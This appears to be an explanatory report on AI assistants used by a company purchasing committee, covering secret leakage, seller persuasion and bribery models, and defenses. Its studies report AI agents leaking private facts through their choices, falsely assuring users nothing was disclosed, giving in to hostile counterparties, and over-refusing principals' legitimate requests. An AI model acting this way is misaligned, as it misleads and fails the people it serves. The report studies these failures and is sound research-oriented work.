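After six questions, Support knows the ceiling to within $1,000. Each answer is harmless on its own and contains no restricted text. Support might not be trying to discover the ceiling, since somebody choosing optional features would naturally ask these questions.

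*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of leak with agents that browse the web. For example, an agent might read that its user belongs to a trade union and later register the user for an event. The event's website lets people sign up through the union or without naming an organization. Choosing the union would reveal the user's membership, even if the agent never mentioned it.

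Agents revealed the secret through their choices in 61.1% of sessions, even though the user had told them not to disclose personal details and a neutral choice was always available. In 34.5% of those sessions, the agent falsely assured the user that it hadn't disclosed anything. An assistant's assurance that it kept the ceiling private is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Shahriar and colleagues define such a leak by asking whether the agent's behavior depends on the secret. Applied to the assistant's replies, a leak is possible if, for some pair of secrets $s$ and $s'$,

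$$\Pr(\text{reply} \mid \text{secret} = s) \neq \Pr(\text{reply} \mid \text{secret} = s')$$

when everything Support already knows stays the same. In practice, the company can give the assistant a ceiling of $210,000 in one test and $250,000 in another, and ask it the same questions as Support. If the answers differ in any systematic way, Support could learn something from them.

An assistant that withholds private information might still hint at it through its choice of words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but a second model, shown two stories and asked which one went with a given word, was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Telling the models to avoid anything related to the word often backfired, because the stories then stayed so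 far from the subject that the avoidance was itself a clue. Short jokes leaked nothing, which suggests that replies about the budget should be short and use fixed wording.

A member could also study the assistant's behavior over time to infer private information. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations and used prediction programs to estimate each buyer's private budget from its offers. The estimates were close in 82–83% of cases, and adding random noise to the offers reduced this to 33–40%. The simulated buyers' budgets were unusually easy to estimate because a formula raised their offers steadily toward the budget. Noise would also be a poor remedy inside a company, because Support needs reliable advice.

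### What belongs in the prompt and what belongs in software

Privacy instructions in a prompt help, but not enough to protect important information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of agents that negotiate while holding private information, explicit instructions lowered GPT-5's leakage rate from 35.1% to 25.0%. GPT-5 is now old, but the newer models tested by Gupta and colleagues also had strong privacy instructions and still revealed many facts they should have left out.

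Software is more dependable for rules that somebody can state exactly. If the assistant can order a paid extension only after Finance approves it in the purchasing system, Support can't talk it into extending the trial. The software will also enforce a wrong permission, so someone has to keep the list of permissions up to date.

The prompt is still the right place to handle tasks that need judgment, such as telling Support politely that Finance has overruled it, or noticing that two instructions don't really conflict. A language model could also check replies for hints of private information that a text search would miss. Gupta and colleagues tested two filters that check or clean up an assistant's output, and each cut inappropriate sharing to about 6%. But with the filters, the assistant gathered only 75–78% of the facts it needed, while GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter gathered 97%.

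The company should keep the budget ceiling away from any model that writes to Support. A small program can compare each formal proposal with the ceiling and send the result only to Finance, which then decides. Whenever Support asks what the company can afford, the assistant gives the same reply: "Finance reviews the full cost of each proposal, and I can't predict its decision." The reply is true, and it would be the same whatever the ceiling was.

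If Finance turns down a proposal for $236,000, Support will still learn something about the ceiling. That is unavoidable if the ceiling is to affect the purchase, but Support can no longer find the exact figure by asking six quick questions. However, Support may spend days on a proposal that was never affordable. If this keeps happening, Finance should consider telling Support the ceiling, or at least a rough range.

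## How sellers use divisions within the group

Sellers also talk privately with the three heads, and a seller who knows that the heads disagree can choose whom to approach and what to tell each one. Salespeople have taught each other how to do this for decades, and economists have worked out how much a seller could gain from it.

### What salespeople learn to do

The classic text is Bonoma's 1982 article *Major Sales*, which Harvard Business Review put first in the collection *HBR's 10 Must Reads on Sales*. Writing for a sales magazine, Bonoma summed up the lesson as "companies don't buy, people do." He contended that sellers who paid attention to those people would sell more. Like much of the advice that salespeople pass on, this comes from experience rather than from a test, though it may well be right.

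Sellers usually start by mapping who influences the purchase. Bonoma tells sales teams to find out what kind of power each important manager has, such as expert power, which comes from colleagues' trust in their judgment, or status power, which comes from their position. In one small company, it mattered whether a manager belonged to the founding family. A sales trainer's blog post, Selling Energy's *Who Really Does the Buying*, recommends drawing "influencer maps." Another, Partners in Excellence's *How many people are involved in the customer buying decision?*, advises sellers to look for personal agendas as well as business reasons. Such maps are probably often wrong. Managers and users in the same small printing firm seldom agreed about who had influence, and a salesperson usually knows less than either.

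Sellers also try to recruit a champion, a member who argues for one seller inside the group. There is some experimental evidence that this works. In *Information Distribution, Source Credibility and Claim Strength*, Krapfel (1979) had 101 employees of a large manufacturer choose between photocopiers, mostly in pairs. He varied how much information one member of each group received, and whether it came from an independent testing service or a little-known salesman. More information made that member more confident, and getting it from the testing service probably did too.

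After the discussion, the other members rated how strongly that person had argued for one seller. The group chose the person's original favorite in 48 of 53 cases when the rating was high and in 19 of 31 when it was low. But the ratings came after the decision, so members may have remembered the person as arguing strongly because their favorite won. An experiment with 176 students gave much weaker results.

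Krapfel's preliminary survey of 61 undergraduates suggests why a seller would want someone inside the buyer's firm to make the argument. The students gave a friend inside their own firm a combined score of 9.7 for trustworthiness and competence, compared with 8.3 for a salesman from a long-standing supplier and 6.0 for one from a new, small firm.

A gatekeeper may stop a seller from reaching potential champions, so salespeople also look for other routes into the company. Rackham (1989), in *Major account sales strategy*, covers the purchasing channel and where to find the decision-maker. Pettigrew (1975), in *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process*, shows why this access matters. He studied four decisions to buy computers at one large English firm between 1957 and 1968, with several suppliers competing for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Gatekeepers could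 shape the outcome to suit their own position in the firm's politics. Some suppliers also had better access to powerful people and knew more about how power worked in the firm.

That is good evidence that gatekeepers can matter, but it comes from only one firm, so it doesn't establish how often sellers benefit from going around them. A related study, *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), argues that gatekeepers have more room to filter information when a decision is new and uncertain. *Gatekeeping in organizational purchasing* (Theng Lau, Razzaque and Ong, 2003) found that little was still known about how gatekeepers behave.

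Once sellers can reach the members, they often give each one a different case. Support hears about faster replies, Security about encryption and Finance about savings. Gartner found in its 2025 survey that this can backfire. It estimates that material tailored to individuals had a 59% negative impact on consensus, while material tailored to the whole group had a 20% positive impact. Gartner attributes this to individual pitches confirming what each member already thinks. Because these are survey results, they could also reflect sellers making more individual pitches to groups that were already divided.

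Finally, sellers try to shape the criteria before the company invites bids. CBS News' *Getting to Know the Decision-Makers* says that purchasing staff and department managers may have more influence while the company sets specifications, and that technical staff may have more later. If the seller of A had persuaded Support to require a mobile app at that stage, the original bid C would have been eliminated before anyone scored it. The seller of C could have eliminated A by persuading Finance to require a fixed price. The advice is sales lore, but the flying club's vote on aircraft showed that early choices about procedure can decide a result.

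An assistant might notice these tactics in the following ways.

| Tactic | What the assistant might see | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping influence | A seller asks who objected to the last purchase | The seller wants to prepare answers |
| Recruiting a champion | One head starts using a seller's figures and phrases | The head checked the figures and agrees with them |
| Going around a gatekeeper | A head mentions a price that the purchasing officer has never seen | The officer was on vacation |
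| Giving each member a different case | Three summaries of one product contain different promises | The heads asked different questions |
| Shaping the criteria | A new requirement fits only one product | The company really needs it |

### How these tactics can help the buyer

Champions do useful work. Somebody has to read the documentation, get answers from the seller and explain the product to colleagues, and a member who likes the product is the most likely to volunteer. Krapfel found that, among the practitioners, the relationship between a member's advocacy and the group's rating of the seller almost disappeared once he controlled for the member's prior confidence. He suggests that a confident member may influence the choice just by sharing information. His results suggest that this may matter more than arguing.

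Many sellers also want the members to agree. Gartner advises sellers to help members understand each other's views, and buyers who received material relevant to the whole group were three times as likely to report a high-quality deal. A seller whose bid is ahead has good reason to follow this advice, because a divided group may buy nothing.

However, the company's present supplier gains from a deadlock, since the contract for the old system renews on June 30. A seller in third place may also welcome a delay. To judge whether a seller's help is likely to bring the heads to agreement, the assistant can first ask what that seller gains if they don't agree.

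Even a seller who wants the committee to agree may want it to agree on a bad product. The theory of persuasion shows how much easier it can be to get that agreement when the seller can talk to each member privately.

### One public message or three private ones

Suppose the seller of C also offers a module that drafts replies to customers. The three heads will vote on it, and two yes votes will approve it. Each head starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the module is good for the company, and will vote yes if that chance rises to at least 50%. The seller knows whether the module is good and wants to sell it either way.

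If the seller reveals nothing, all three heads vote no. If it always tells the truth, it makes the sale 30% of the time. It can raise that rate by misleading them in some of the bad cases.

Economists analyze this problem with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) applies to voting. The seller first commits to a policy for what to report in each case. For instance, the seller might arrange a test that every good module and some bad ones pass. The members know the policy and draw the correct conclusions from what they hear.

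Let $q$ be the chance that a member hears "buy" when the module is bad. If members always hear "buy" when it is good, then someone who hears "buy" should believe that it is good with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

This is at least 50% when $q$ is at most 3/7, or about 42.9%. With one public message, the seller can therefore say "buy" in all the good cases and 42.9% of the bad ones. The seller then wins approval 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time.

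With private messages, the seller needs to mislead only two heads in any bad case. The policy works as follows:

1. If the module is good, all three heads hear "buy."
2. If it is bad, the seller decides at random whether to mislead anyone, and does so 64.3% of the time.
3. When it does, it picks two heads at random and tells them "buy." The third hears "don't buy."
4. In the remaining bad cases, all three hear "don't buy."

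Each head hears "buy" in two-thirds of the misleading cases, and two-thirds of 64.3% is 42.9%, the same as before. Anyone who hears "buy" is therefore still 50% sure that the module is good and votes yes. But the seller now wins approval 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.643 = 75% of the time. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such modules, of which 300 are good.

| Policy | Good modules approved | Bad modules approved | Total approved |
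|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the truth | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| One public message | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Private messages | 300 | 450 | 750 |

Under the private policy, 60% of approved modules are bad, even though each head who hears "buy" is right to be 50% sure that the module is good. The seller gains from this policy because every lie makes "buy" less believable to the people who might hear it. A public lie makes it less believable to all three heads, even though the seller needs only two votes.

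The advantage is larger when the seller has to convince a smaller share of the members. If a product needs $k$ votes out of $n$, the seller can win approval with probability $0.3(1 + n/k)$, up to a maximum of 100%. That is 80% when three of five members must approve. When all the members must approve, it is 60%, the same as without private messages.

Knowing who really decides can be as useful to a seller as talking privately. If only Support's vote counted and Support needed to be just 40% sure, a seller could win approval 75% of the time with a single message. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) examines a lobbyist who adjusts information to the decision-maker in this way. In one of its examples, the member who is easier to persuade becomes more likely to enact a bad policy, but also more likely to enact a good one.

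#### What happens if members compare messages

The private policy depends on the heads not talking to each other. If all three compare messages, they can tell that the module is good if there are three "buy" messages and bad if there are two. Even if only two compare, they find a contradiction in two-thirds of the misleading cases. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) points out that the public model fits better when people share their private information, which it says happens frequently.

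An assistant that hears from all three heads is well placed to make this comparison. A real seller would probably leave the third head alone rather than say anything as obvious as "don't buy." The assistant might see that Support and Security have each spoken to a delighted customer, while Finance has heard nothing for two weeks.

#### What happens if the seller can't commit

The 75% also requires the seller to limit how often it misleads the heads. Once it knows that a module is bad, it would rather mislead two heads every time than 64.3% of the time. If the heads expect that, someone who hears "buy" will be only 39% sure that the module is good, and nobody will buy. A seller may hold back to protect its reputation, but that is more plausible for a large supplier than for one that expects to sell to the company once.

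*Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) studies sellers who can't commit to a policy. They can still gain from private messages if members start out more optimistic. In the example, raising the initial 30% to 40% would be enough. The seller could mislead two heads in every bad case, leave each of them exactly 50% sure the module is good, and sell every module, good or bad. With a public message it would sell none, because the heads would know the seller always says "buy."

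#### Splitting members in public

When members want different things, a seller can sometimes split them even if it tells them all the same thing. Castiglioni and colleagues give an example with three voters that fits a buying committee well. Suppose a seller will add one of three features next year, each equally likely. Support wants the first, Security the second and Finance the third.

Voting for the product is worth 1 to a head who gets the feature they want and −1 to a head who doesn't. Voting against it is worth −0.25. Before the heads know which feature the product will have, voting for it is worth −1/3 on average, which is worse than −0.25, so all three vote no. If the seller announced the feature, only the head who wanted it would vote yes.

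Instead, the seller tells everyone one feature it will not add, chosen at random from the two it has rejected. The two heads who want other features now each have a 50% chance of getting what they want, so a yes vote is worth 0 to them. Both vote yes, and the seller wins every time with a product that suits only one head. An assistant would see this as a product plan that rules out a feature without committing to any.

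### What changes when members think about being decisive

So far, each head has voted as if deciding alone. A more careful head would notice that a vote matters only when the other two disagree with each other. Suppose Support hears "buy" under the private policy. If the module is good, the other two have also heard "buy" and will approve it anyway. If it is bad, exactly one of them has heard "buy," so Support's vote decides the result. Support's yes can therefore change the result only when the module is bad, so Support should vote no.

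The private policy fails if the heads reason this way. *Persuading Strategic Voters*, an earlier version of the paper by Kerman and colleagues, looks for the best policy under which members can still sensibly vote as their own message suggests. Unless approval must be unanimous, no member's vote is ever decisive under that policy. With three members, this means sending everyone the same message, which returns the seller's chance of approval to 60%. With five members and three votes needed, the seller would have to convince four of them, and its chance would fall from 80% to 67.5%.

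The published version, *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023), describes an even better result for the seller, in which everybody votes yes regardless of the messages. This is technically stable because no single member can change the outcome by voting no. Kerman and colleagues call it "unappealing," and a committee whose members could talk to each other would probably avoid it.

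Private messages can still help the seller in other models. In Chan, Gupta and colleagues' *Pivotal persuasion* (2019), the majority decides, but some members have more to lose personally by voting yes than others. A department head, for example, might be blamed for a bad purchase. Chan and colleagues find that private communication makes approval more likely, and that members with less to lose are more likely to vote for a bad option. But the seller can't be certain of approval if every member, deciding alone and without persuasion, would have rejected the option.

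Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, study groups in which everyone must agree. Each member can assume that the others have said yes, since otherwise their own vote makes no difference. In their model, members need different amounts of convincing, and what is good for one is related to what is good for the others.

If the evidence shown to each member can depend only on that member's own situation, the seller does best by treating members differently. Some approve without learning anything, some get partial information, and the most demanding get full information. For example, Security might receive a complete audit while Support receives a brochure. An assistant can infer from this difference whom the seller probably considers hardest to convince, but shouldn't treat it as proof of deception.

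In the model in Wang's *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (2015), however, the sender does no better with private messages than with public ones, and may do worse. The answer depends largely on how members reason. According to *Social Media and Democracy* (2022), most studies find some strategic voting, but the large majority of voters usually don't vote strategically. That evidence comes from elections, and people in a group of three can more easily imagine casting the deciding vote. Still, a busy head of support is unlikely to work through the argument about being decisive, so 75% may be the more realistic figure when the heads don't compare messages.

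### Persuading one member to bring the others along

A seller can also win over one member whose approval persuades the rest. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) analyzes this strategy for a seller who can hand out a detailed, truthful report. Members don't know whether they would benefit from the product, and finding out takes time and effort. In the simplest version, the group has two members and both must approve.

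Suppose a member gains 10 from a good product, loses 10 from a bad one, and loses 2 by reading the report. The member's choice then depends on how likely they think they are to benefit.

| Chance of benefiting | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Refuses | Refuses without reading it |
| 20% to 50% | Refuses | Reads it and approves if the product would help |
| 50% to 80% | Approves | Reads it and approves if the product would help |
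| Above 80% | Approves | Approves without reading it |

Support has a 60% chance of benefiting from a product and Finance has a 30% chance. Any product that benefits Finance also benefits Support. If the seller gives the report to Finance, it makes the sale 30% of the time.

The seller does better by giving the report only to Support, which reads it and approves 60% of the time. Finance knows that Support has read the report, so if Support approves, Finance's chance of benefiting rises to 0.3/0.6, or 50%. That is just enough for Finance to approve without reading anything. This doubles the seller's chance of a sale to 60%. Caillaud and Tirole call this a "persuasion cascade."

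This strategy can fail if Support is too enthusiastic. If Support's chance of benefiting were 70%, its approval would raise Finance's chance only to 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The seller would have to give Finance the report, and the chance of a sale would fall back to 30%. If Support's chance were above 80%, it wouldn't read the report, and Finance would learn nothing from its approval.

This complicates the sales advice to concentrate on people who already like the seller. The most useful champion is someone whose colleagues believe they could have said no. (Caillaud and Tirole use "champion" for the member who is too keen to read the report.)

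A cascade also requires members whose interests align. If Support likes bid A for the features that make it expensive, Finance may take Support's approval as evidence against A. Security would probably be better at persuading Finance to accept A, because both prefer C and Finance would expect Security to have looked for problems with A.

Caillaud and Tirole show that this strategy, unlike the private messages in the voting example, can work equally well for the seller when members talk to each other, though they describe the result as fragile. They also find that members never gain by blocking the seller's communication with one of them if the members are alike, or if a good product would help them more than a bad one would hurt. For example, perhaps nobody would have read the report if the seller had not talked privately with Support.

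But the seller has no reason to tell members more than it needs to. If both members already have at least a 50% chance of benefiting, it asks them to approve without a report, even if they would have liked to read one. In some cases it also gains by keeping each member unsure whether the others are in favor.

An assistant might see a seller share less information as more committee members favor its product, or hear from Finance that "Support has already signed off." It can check whether Support has approved the product and, if so, whether anyone there read the report first.

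### Promises that pay only if a vote is decisive

In theory, the seller's cheapest tactic is a promise it almost never has to keep. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can pay more for a decisive vote can control a committee's decision at almost no cost. In the paper's example, a developer wants to buy a green space that three neighbors own together. Selling would leave all three worse off, but the sale needs only a majority vote. The developer offers each neighbor a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive.

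The same offer would work on the three heads if a bad product caused each of them trouble equivalent to losing $5,000. The seller would privately promise each head $1 for a yes vote and another $5,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows how one head would fare.

| How many others vote yes | This head votes no | This head votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 |
| One | $0 | −$5,000 + $5,000 + $1 = $1 |
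| Both | −$5,000 | −$4,999 |

Voting yes leaves each head $1 better off in every row, so all three vote yes. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive. The seller pays $3 for a decision that costs the heads $15,000 in total. If one head had made the decision alone, the seller would have had to pay at least $5,000, so a committee can be easier to corrupt than a single person.

The heads can't solve this by discussing the offers and agreeing to vote no, because each could still gain $1 by breaking the agreement. They would need a binding agreement that penalized a yes vote.

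Dal Bó also shows that the trick depends heavily on the details. If the seller can pay only for a yes vote or for the final result, and not for casting the deciding vote, the price rises to about $10,000. If voting for a bad product also cost each head $1,000 in reputation, whatever the committee decided, the seller would have to spend about $3,000. The trick fails if every member must approve.

The seller also has to see how everyone voted, and the heads have to trust the seller to pay. Dal Bó suggests that such cheap influence could help explain why some American interest groups get political benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spend. This suggestion is about politics rather than purchasing, and it is not evidence that anyone has used the scheme.

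A payment to a department head would be a bribe, but a seller could make a similar promise to a department. It might offer Support, Security and Finance a small training session each for backing its bid, and a year of free consulting to whichever department "makes the difference." An assistant would see only a minor perk with an odd condition in any one private channel. It would have to compare the channels to see that all three heads had received the same offer. Even then, the seller's intent might be hard to judge, because free training for the support agents could be a good reason to choose a bid.

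## Keeping sellers from splitting the group

The seller of the reply-drafting module did best by telling the three heads different things in private. That works only while the heads don't compare what they heard, so the easiest defense is for the assistant to collect what each seller says and show it to all three.

### Pooling sellers' messages

With private messages, the seller won approval 75% of the time. If the assistant shows all three messages to all three heads, approval falls to 30%, and every approved module is good.

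Once the seller knows that the heads share messages, it will drop the policy that no longer works and send one public message, its best option, which wins approval 60% of the time. The table shows the company's results from 1,000 modules, 300 of them good, assuming that a bad module loses the company as much as a good one gains.

| Situation | Good modules approved | Bad modules approved | Good minus bad |
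|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, not shared | 300 | 450 | −150 |
| Private messages, shared before the seller adapts | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| One public message | 300 | 300 | 0 |

In the long run, pooling keeps out only 150 of the 450 bad modules, and the company ends up no better off than if it had refused every module. A trial of the assistant that ended before sellers adapted would make pooling look much better than it is.

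Pooling can still work when only some members cooperate. If only Support and Finance share their messages, and both need to be 50% sure, they will always vote the same way. The seller needs two votes, so it has to convince both of them, which it can do at most 60% of the time.

The assistant can pool only what reaches it, and salespeople like to telephone. Before a vote, it should ask each head who has contacted them, what the seller promised and whether the promise is in writing. It should record "nobody" as an answer, because a seller who avoids one head leaves no message to compare. An entry in the shared log might read:

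> The seller of C told Support on April 2 that agents rewrite fewer than one draft in ten. It told Security on April 4 that a person must check every draft. It has not contacted Finance. The assistant has asked the seller to explain to all three heads how much time the module saves.

Both statements may be true. But Support may be expecting time savings that its agents will lose to checking drafts, and Finance may be about to pay for those savings.

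The log should contain what sellers say and leave out the heads' private scores and objections. The company should also tell sellers that it shares their messages, which is fair to them and may discourage them from contradicting themselves in private. Some sellers will then say less. If a seller will show its security audit only to Security, the log can record that the audit exists and who has read it. The company needn't ban private meetings, since Caillaud and Tirole found that members often lose by blocking them.

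### Choosing who has to be convinced

Pooling doesn't help when a seller divides the heads publicly, as in the example where it announced one feature it wouldn't add. The company can also change how many heads the seller has to convince.

Suppose Support will approve the module if it is at least 50% sure that the module is good, while Finance needs to be 60% sure and Security 75%. All three start out 30% sure. If the head with the deciding vote needs the probability that the module is good to be at least $t$, the seller's best public message wins approval with probability $0.3/t$.

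| Who has to approve | Approval with a public message | Bad modules approved per 1,000 | Approval with private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, the most lenient | 60% | 300 | 60% |
| Any two heads | 50% | 200 | 60% |
| All three heads | 40% | 100 | 40% |

All 300 good modules are approved in every row, because the seller designs the test and has no reason to design one that a good module would fail. A stricter rule only makes it harder to get bad modules approved. Requiring all three votes also removes the advantage of private messages. When two votes are enough, private messages let the seller mislead Support and Finance in some of the bad cases and Support and Security in others.

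In an earlier paper also called *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) studied such votes in general, using the example of a politician who designs a pilot test to win support for a policy. They found that when a simple majority decides, most voters never gain from the politician's test and may lose from it. In the second row of the table, for example, an approved module has a 60% chance of being good. That is more than Support needs, exactly what Finance needs and too little for Security, so only Support gains. When all three must approve, the chance rises to 75%, so Support and Finance gain and Security breaks even.

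The strongest result requires voters to agree about which facts make a proposal better, and to agree on whether to approve it once they know all the facts. Every voter then does at least as well under unanimity as under any other number of required votes, because unanimity forces the politician to run a more informative test.

#### Letting the most demanding member decide

Committee members can also investigate for themselves, at some cost in time. Akkar, in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, adds this possibility and asks which voting procedure is best. The answer is to let one person decide, namely the member who would need the most certainty before approving without any further checks. No other procedure approves more good policies, approves fewer bad ones or costs the members less effort. The argument goes like this:

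1. The demanding member would investigate unless she were already sure enough. The person seeking approval, a lobbyist in the paper, prefers to supply that certainty himself, so she has no need to investigate.
2. The lobbyist makes sure she never rejects a good policy, since he could always have shown her better evidence for it.
3. Evidence that convinces her would convince the other members too. Under any other procedure, the lobbyist could therefore present the same evidence and win at least as often.
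4. She already approves every good policy, so a procedure that approves more often must be approving more bad ones.

The option to test a module is valuable even if nobody uses it. Suppose Security could test the module fairly easily and would want to be 90% sure it was good before skipping the test. The seller would then win approval only a third of the time, and 33 of 1,000 modules would be both bad and approved. An assistant that makes testing easier should raise that 90% threshold.

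#### When members disagree about what is good

Akkar assumes that everyone wants good policies to pass and bad ones to fail. Without that assumption, putting one member in charge can be a bad idea. In Alonso and Câmara's first example, a proposal has three equally likely versions. Each version gives one of the three voters a payoff of 1.1 and the other two a payoff of -1, while rejecting the proposal gives everyone 0.

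Every version of the proposal hurts the group more than it helps, so the group should refuse. Under majority rule, the politician can still win every vote by using the same trick the seller used when ruling out a feature. If one voter decides alone, the politician only needs to make that voter 47.6% sure of being the winner. This succeeds 70% of the time, and the other two voters then bear the loss. If all three must agree, the proposal never passes.

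The choice between bids A and C is partly a disagreement of this kind. Support cares most about the daily work and Finance about the price, and no test can show which is right. If the company let Security decide because it is the hardest to convince, it would choose C based on Security's one-point preference. Requiring unanimity would avoid that, but any department head could then keep the old system by refusing to agree.

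A strict rule can also block good products when the seller's choice of evidence is limited. Akkar gives an example of a lobbyist who has only two tests available to persuade two members. One member needs to be 80% sure that a policy is good, the other needs to be 60% sure, and both start at 50%. If the stricter member decides, the lobbyist has to use a test that passes 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. If the more lenient member decides, he uses the other test, which passes every good policy and two-thirds of the bad ones. Out of 500 good and 500 bad policies, the stricter member approves 400 good and 100 bad, and the lenient one approves 500 good and 333 bad. Which result is better depends on how much harm a bad policy does.

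This is closer to ordinary software buying, where the seller may have little to offer except a trial and some customer references. The committee should be careful even with references. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician who can choose who endorses a proposal does best with someone less keen on it than the politician but keener than the voters. A satisfied customer picked by the sales department fits that description fairly well, so the committee should choose whom to call from a longer list.

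The company can use both kinds of rule. It should accept a factual claim, such as that the module stores customer data safely, only if the most demanding qualified member accepts the evidence. This is much like Security's limited veto. For preferences, the heads should keep their standing rule.

### Fixing criteria and disclosing contacts

The voters in Alonso and Câmara's model could do even better by promising to refuse any proposal that hadn't passed a fully informative test, but they wouldn't keep the promise. After a good but imperfect test, a majority would want to approve the proposal anyway, and the minority would find it hard to prove in court that the test wasn't fully informative.

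A company's chief executive can hold the heads to a promise, but someone has to be able to tell when they break it. The promise should therefore set a standard the purchasing officer can check, such as "agents can send at least 400 of 500 drafts without major changes", because "sufficient evidence of quality" is too vague. The heads should agree on the figure before they see any results. Otherwise, they may choose one that fits the results and believe they had intended it from the start.

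Public buyers work under rules of this kind. A 2014 European Union directive requires them to state their award criteria in the tender documents. If a bidder helped prepare the purchase, the buyer must also give the other bidders any relevant information that came out of that work. In the United States, federal employees generally may not accept gifts from companies seeking business with their agency, with exceptions such as very small gifts. A private company can adopt these ideas without the paperwork of a public tender.

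Even if the committee fixes its criteria before bids arrive, a seller may already have influenced them. If the seller of A had already persuaded Support to require a mobile app, a fixed list would have protected that seller's advantage. The log should start when the company first discusses the purchase, and it should record who proposed each requirement and any seller who suggested it. The assistant can then check how many products meet each requirement. If only one does, the requirement may still be necessary, but the heads should know that only one product meets it before they adopt it.

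Criteria can also be too rigid. Support learned how much the mobile app mattered only by looking closely at the bids. If the heads discover a new need, they should be able to agree to add it, as long as they write down why and give every seller time to respond.

Gifts need more than disclosure, since Dal Bó's scheme works even if all three heads know about the offers. Three further rules would make such a scheme much harder to run:

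- Any benefit a seller offers, including free training, goes to the company and into the bid.
- No benefit may depend on who supported the seller.
- The company tells sellers the decision but not how each head voted.

The last rule matters because a seller can't reliably pay for a decisive vote that it can't see. A head could still privately tell the seller how they voted, so the company also needs an ordinary ban on accepting personal payments.

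### Whether an AI agent stays loyal under pressure

All these defenses depend on the assistant not helping the seller. But it may have to answer a seller's questions, negotiate a price or draft an email, and language models tend to help whoever is talking to them.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a test of this problem called PrincipalBench. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, so has a commercial interest in the subject. The test has 75 items, 25 of which the researchers wrote after they finished training their own models. In each item, a principal briefs the agent and names facts to withhold, private limits or positions to defend. Another language model then plays the other party and tries to get information or concessions from the agent.

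The six failure types would look something like this in the software purchase:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells a seller that the budget ceiling is $230,000 |
| Capitulation | It accepts the second-year price increase because the seller says the offer ends today |
| Posture | It lets slip that the company is in a hurry to replace its old system |
| Authoring | It says nothing in the chat but mentions the ceiling in an email it drafts |
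| Moderation | It tells a seller which support agent complained about the trial |
| Sanity | It refuses to summarize Finance's own notes for Finance |

The last type catches agents that protect secrets by refusing everything.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on a core set of 36 items under each of three sets of instructions, one of which didn't mention loyalty. Nine models failed 5.5% to 19.5% of the time. Li and Shi call these models selective because they mostly resisted the other party while still helping their principal. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed 53.6% to 75.3% of the time, mainly by refusing legitimate requests. GLM-4.6 failed 46% of the time.

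| Group | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a fact | Refused, new items | Leaked, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective models | 14% | 12% | 9% | 18% |
| Over-refusing models | 67% | 3% | 82% | 1% |

The selective models also revealed a private limit, such as a lowest acceptable price, in 9% of conversations on the new items, which is a lot for a company that negotiates every week. The maker's name doesn't help much in choosing a model, since Qwen3-32B was selective and Qwen3.5-27B was not. All 13 models have successors, so the individual scores are less useful than the method.

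#### Two remedies and a trade-off

Li and Shi's first remedy was a prompt with seven rules, including rules to treat the other party as a stranger, decline without naming what is being withheld, and keep offers away from the principal's real limit. In a single run, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, but they made no clear difference to the selective models as a group. They made the over-refusing models worse, with GPT-5 mini's failures, for example, rising from 44% to 76%.

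The rules also made some agents suspicious of their own principal. An agent with the rules wrongly refused on nine of 12 items designed to provoke this mistake. Labeling each message to show whether the reader was the principal or a third party cut this to three. A committee's assistant needs such labels even more, because it has to distinguish three heads from each other as well as from the sellers.

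The second remedy trained small models to imitate the word-by-word predictions of a larger model that had the seven rules. One small model's average failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 when scored by one AI judge, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 when scored by a second, a drop that could easily be chance.

Neither remedy produced an agent that both leaked very rarely and very rarely refused wrongly. More training rounds, more data and reinforcement learning didn't either. Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's account that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. When Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, the model became more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

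Li and Shi call the trade-off structural, but that claim goes further than their evidence. Their training experiments used small models, and the Opus case involves honesty rather than refusals. Software can also do things a prompt can't. For example, Harness-MU raised usefulness on Muses-Bench without lowering privacy, though the secrets there were easier to search for than a hint that the buyer is in a hurry.

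### What buying agents respond to

An agent that keeps every secret can still choose badly. In two 2025 studies of AI shopping agents, some of the factors that influenced the agents' choices had little to do with the product.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES and varied the position, price, rating and labels of eight products at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling agents to ignore position didn't help much, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Two of the researchers work for the company MyCustomAI.

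The agents also sometimes missed small advantages. When one product was rated 0.1 points higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

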